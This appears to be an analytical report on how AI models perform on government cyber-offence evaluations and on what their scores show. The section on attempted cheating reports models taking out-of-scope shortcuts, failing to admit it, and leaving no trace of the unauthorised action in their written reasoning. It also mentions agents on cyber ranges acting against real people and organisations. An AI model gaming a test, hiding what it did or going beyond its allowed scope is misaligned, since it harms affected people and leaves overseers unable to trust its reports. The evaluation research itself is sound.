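Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the two institutes' joint test included only The Last Ones and ExploitBench, not the suite. ExploitBench is a public test with 41 tasks on developing exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 the same way as the other open models once anyone could download it, but there is no known public score for it on the suite.

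Peter Haigh of the NCSC used the institute's estimate of the lag, which he put at four to six months, to predict that open models with cyber skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's would probably appear during 2027, Help Net Security reported. The prediction is reasonable as a rough warning, but it assumes that a lag measured on older, weaker models will also hold for much stronger ones.

### Harder ranges

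Models began completing the institute's first ranges soon after the suite became saturated. When AISI published GPT-5.5's results in April, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

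The institute then built harder ranges. One of them, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine and blocks some outdated, less secure ways for machines to communicate. OpenAI says it is about as difficult overall as The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished the range. GPT-5.5 reached step 21 in 1 of 10 attempts.

Zero Energy was a much bigger change, with no planted route through the network. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately managed networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. An agent is told only to gain administrative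 control of the research network's Windows systems.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reported.

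The models also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute described this as "original and experimental security research". A task in the suite is less likely to show this kind of work, because its designer has usually planted a particular weakness to find.

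A misconfigured router made Zero Energy easier than the institute intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The test therefore did not show whether the models could have broken into the network from outside. The network's machines had automated protection, but there were no people or AI systems to respond to the attack.

Even without the mistake, one range would be a crude way to compare models. Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for GPT-6 Astra, so it hasn't yet produced a score between 0 and 100%. The suite has dozens of tasks at different levels of difficulty, so it could track gradual improvement over several years. Twelve successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 22%, and they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a different network. AISI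 had a similar reason for not using its ranges to estimate time horizons in May, when it had only two.

Cost and speed can still separate models that always succeed. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute could make a similar comparison on the saturated parts of the suite by publishing how many tokens each model uses per success. This would also be cheaper, because the earlier estimate for all 475 runs of the suite is close to the cost of eleven GPT-6 Astra runs at the median price, about $4,700.

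According to Mathur, the institute plans to strengthen the barriers between Zero Energy's networks and to test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside. In May, the institute said it was adding active defences to its cyber tests.

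## What does a high score show about real hacking ability?

GPT-5.5's scores are good evidence that it can find and exploit a planted weakness, but much weaker evidence that it could break into a well-defended organisation. Cheating and memorised answers probably account for little of its 71.4% on the expert tier, but short tasks with guaranteed solutions leave out much of what makes a real attack hard.

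### Attempted cheating

In its July 2026 study, AISI defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was outside a task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models. The article gives a run count only for GPT-5.4, and the other four counts are inferred from the percentages.

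| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Number out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

The study probably covered the whole suite, since five attempts at each of 95 tasks make 475 runs. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. It thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

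A cheating attempt doesn't raise a score unless it produces the flag. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, searched the records of its own tests and found many more attempts than successes. The UK institute relies on manual transcript reviews and knows of no successful cheating in its published scores.

This assurance depends on the quality of the review. An attempt on an advanced task can run to 50 million tokens, far more than anyone could read closely, and AISI hasn't said how much of each transcript its staff read. CAISI warns that full manual review can take too long to be practical, while spot-checks may miss rare behaviour. The automated monitor in the July study can also miss cases, so AISI treats the rates in the table as lower bounds.

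Asking the models whether they cheated is little help, because they didn't reliably admit it and described cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning is also unreliable evidence. Reviewers couldn't fully see GPT-5.5's reasoning, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

Missed cheating could have inflated these scores. At a rate of 11.4%, GPT-5.5 would have tried to cheat in about 12 of its 105 attempts at expert tasks. If all 12 produced a flag and reviewers missed every one, its honest success rate would be roughly 60%. Under the same assumptions, Mythos Preview's rate would fall to about 61% and GPT-5.4's to about 38%. Mythos Preview would then rank above GPT-5.5, and both would still lead GPT-5.4.

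AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, so the true cheating rate on expert tasks could be higher than 11.4%. Even so, cheating could explain most of GPT-5.5's score only if it were very common on those tasks, usually successful and nearly always missed.

In July 2026, agents on two cyber ranges acted against real people and organisations, and staff took up to three days to notice. The incident did not occur on the suite's tasks. AISI has since begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

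### Flags without an exploit

A model can also follow the rules and still get a flag without doing the hacking that the task was supposed to test. If the builder of the village library's website had accidentally left a copy of the flag on a public page, the model could read it there, and the program that checks the flag would record a success.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for flags captured without a real exploit in 1,435 attempts by six models, including GPT-5.5, at 240 public challenges. They used AI models to label each step of an attempt and find the first real exploit, then checked whether it came before the flag appeared. Depending on the collection of challenges, 62% to 87% of the flags came after a real exploit. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking.

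Some of the remaining flags still came from good work. In 115 cases the model had worked out the flag in its written reasoning, which may be a good way to solve a cipher. The labels are also imperfect. When security researchers re-judged a sample by hand, they agreed with 94% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 87% of the verdicts that the exploit was missing.

The results varied much more between collections of challenges than between models, which suggests that unearned flags come mostly from how people build the tasks. The figures for public challenges therefore may not hold for the institute's tasks, which might be better or worse. The institute already has the transcripts for a similar audit. It could publish the share of flags that came from an exploit, which would not reveal any task.

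### Memorised answers

Cutting off the internet prevents a model from looking up solutions during a test, but the model may still have seen them in training.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents in five live competitions, where nobody had yet published solutions, and on a public collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. The agents solved 14.4% of the public challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Memorised solutions could explain the difference, but so could harder challenges in the live competitions. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1, were much weaker than GPT-5.5.

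To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues reran the old challenges on two of the models, adding an instruction not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. The number solved fell from 49 out of 360 to 35, a drop they attribute to contaminated training data. However, a model may not be able to ignore what it has memorized, and the instruction also told it to rely only on its own reasoning, which might have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

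Other evidence suggests that memorisation has a smaller effect. *AICrypto* compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that didn't, and models tended to do worse on the ones with solutions. If models were mostly reciting official solutions, they should have done better on those challenges. This doesn't rule out memorisation, since organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to harder challenges, and players may have published their own solutions to the rest.

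Milner and colleagues found even less outright recall. Human reviewers judged that models had remembered nine of the study's 1,056 flags from training, or under 1%, which is low given that the challenges were public. But this figure covers only flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning. A model that remembered how to solve a challenge and then carried out the steps would count as having solved it properly.

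No one has published a comparison of this kind for GPT-5.5 on the institute's tasks. The closest is from May 2024, when models did about as well on ten private problems as on 95 public ones. Those models are long out of date, and ten problems could reveal only a large difference.

GPT-5.5's results are indirect evidence that memorised flags are unlikely to explain much of its expert score. A model that had memorised a flag should produce it quickly and on nearly every attempt. But according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter of its attempts at the expert tasks that it solved at least once. The leading models' scores also rise with larger token budgets, which they wouldn't need to recite a memorised flag.

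Memory of similar problems is harder to rule out. GPT-5.5 might solve the library's cipher task because it has read about the same mathematical flaw elsewhere. A human expert would also draw on such knowledge, and it would be just as useful in a real attack. But a score that depends on it would be a poor guide to how the model handles a kind of flaw that nobody has written about.

Although the suite is secret, some answers could have leaked into training data. The institute could check for this by writing new tasks for a tier and comparing success rates on the old and new ones.

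### A short task and a real attack

The player in the library task knows that the website has a mistake, that the mistake leads to a flag, and that the work is over once the flag is accepted. Someone attacking a real library's website can't assume any of this, because the site might have no serious mistakes, or have one that gives the attacker nothing useful. The attacker has to decide whether an apparent weakness is real, what is worth taking, and when to give up.

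In its post on Mythos Preview, AISI says that even expert tasks test skills in isolation, whereas in a real attack an intruder must link dozens of steps across several machines, over hours or even weeks. Irregular, which helped build the advanced tasks, described the same gap in late 2025. Models were often good at the next small step, such as choosing a command, but bad at sticking to a plan, remembering what they had learned about a network, and changing course when a route failed.

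GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and in May AISI reported a figure of 3 in 10. Even one complete run shows that the model can sometimes carry out an attack from start to finish.

Like a short task, the range has a known goal and a route that its designers know to work. It also gives the agent a starting point inside the network. The Decoder reported that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that the agent faced no consequences for actions that would set off alarms. This is the most serious objection to the range, because it greatly helps an agent that learns by trial and error. On a monitored network, an early mistake might lead staff to disconnect the machine the agent was using.

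AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The same conclusion applies to GPT-5.5. Newer OpenAI models have broken into Zero Energy, a range with automated protection, but their success is weak evidence of what GPT-5.5 could do.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.5 on more demanding tasks. Its web tasks contain 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications, and its network tasks cover eight simulated companies with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks have protective software or honeypots, which are decoys that expose an intruder who touches them. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

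In the standard version of the web tasks, the agent gets only an application's address and must find as many weaknesses as it can. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with more concrete hints, which for web tasks can include which pages are vulnerable and what type of weakness each one has. With hints, its success rate doubled to 33.0% on the web tasks and rose to 46.3% on the network tasks. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding where to look, and a capture-the-flag task removes much of that work by giving the player one small target that is certain to contain a weakness.

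The systems that Liu and colleagues tested also triggered honeypots, left signs that could alert defenders, and got different results when they repeated the same task. Liu and colleagues judged that the systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. These percentages can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 71.4% on the expert tier, because the scaffolds, budgets and ways of counting success differed. But the systems did find previously unknown flaws in popular software, an ability that tasks with planted weaknesses can't measure.

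### Evidence from real systems

In a June 2026 article about using AI to check the government's published code, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will be good at finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. The pilot described in the article nevertheless found critical flaws, at an average of about £32 in tokens per finding. One flaw could have let an outsider run their own code on an automated system supporting a key government digital service. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

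However, these findings don't show that the models could have carried out successful attacks. Other controls already protected against some of the flaws, and people designed the systems the models worked in and checked anything important. The teams also concluded that how they used a model mattered more than which one they chose. The Centre cites research by the institute finding that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well with a good setup. If that is right, the 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on the expert tier may be a poor guide to which would be more useful for this work.

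AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that tested models on a copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs on rented cloud computers. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but held no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that such a researcher shouldn't see.

Several models found and exploited critical flaws that staff hadn't known about. One model linked five steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 in tokens. Staff could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The institute doesn't name the models, so this isn't direct evidence about GPT-5.5. But it shows that recent models can combine several weaknesses in a system that wasn't built as a hacking challenge.

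In the exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the most aggressive behaviour. The lack of alarms on the institute's ranges may therefore matter less for organisations with basic monitoring than for those with better protection. The exercise did not test whether staff could have stopped the agent.

Criminals and spies have used models in real attacks too. Irregular describes the GTG-1002 campaign, disclosed in 2025, in which a skilled team used a model to help with scouting, developing exploits and moving through networks. People chose the targets, made the important decisions and checked the model's work, which sometimes included weaknesses that didn't exist. The case shows that a model can be useful to an attacker without completing an attack alone, and GPT-5.5 is newer and more capable than the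 model used there.

As Epoch AI notes, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because the public version has safeguards, many attackers may not have tried to get around them, and victims often discover or disclose attacks months later.

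### Why the scores may be too low

Several features of the test make models look weaker than they could be when used by a determined attacker. Limited token budgets and simple scaffolds are the best documented. AISI also found refusals and faulty tools when it reviewed transcripts from its 71-task collection. If a tool stops working, an agent may fail a task it has the skill to solve, and the score doesn't distinguish that failure from one caused by a lack of skill.

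The model also works alone on the suite, whereas a real attacker could correct its misunderstandings or suggest a better route. In the institute's cloud exercise, one approach had a security researcher guide the model and follow up its best leads by hand. This approach and the autonomous one both found the flaw behind the five-step route. The comparison doesn't show how much a person adds, but a team could use a model for the parts it does well and do the rest itself.

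Attackers can also choose their targets, so even a low success rate can be useful to them. At the 2-in-10 success rate on The Last Ones, a criminal who attacked 50 equally weak networks would take over about ten, and might not care which ones. This only works if failed attacks require few resources and don't lead to arrest, so it is a bigger concern for poorly protected organisations than for ones that would detect and investigate a failed attack.

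### The same skills in defence

Defenders have to find a weakness before they can fix it, and often have to exploit it to learn how serious it is. Digital Watch reported that the institute made this point about GPT-5.5's results and linked it to the government's preparations for a wave of software patches. Some companies already sell this kind of testing. Irregular says that XBOW, which develops an AI system for testing security, reported that its agent had reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a service where researchers report flaws to the organisations affected.

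Defenders have some advantages in using these models. They can give a model their source code, tell it how their systems are supposed to work, and run it without worrying about alarms. They can also stop once they understand a flaw, while an attacker needs an exploit that works on the live system. A model with GPT-5.5's skills could therefore be useful to a defender even if it couldn't complete an attack on the same organisation.

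But defenders also need skills that the suite doesn't test. A wrong guess at a flag does almost no harm, while engineers have to spend time checking a false report of a vulnerability. In the cloud exercise, having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of those flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers spent so long sorting the reports that this method became the most time-consuming of the three.

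Defenders then have to fix the flaws without breaking anything, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. In the government pilot, agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and the confirmed ones still had to go through each organisation's normal repair process.
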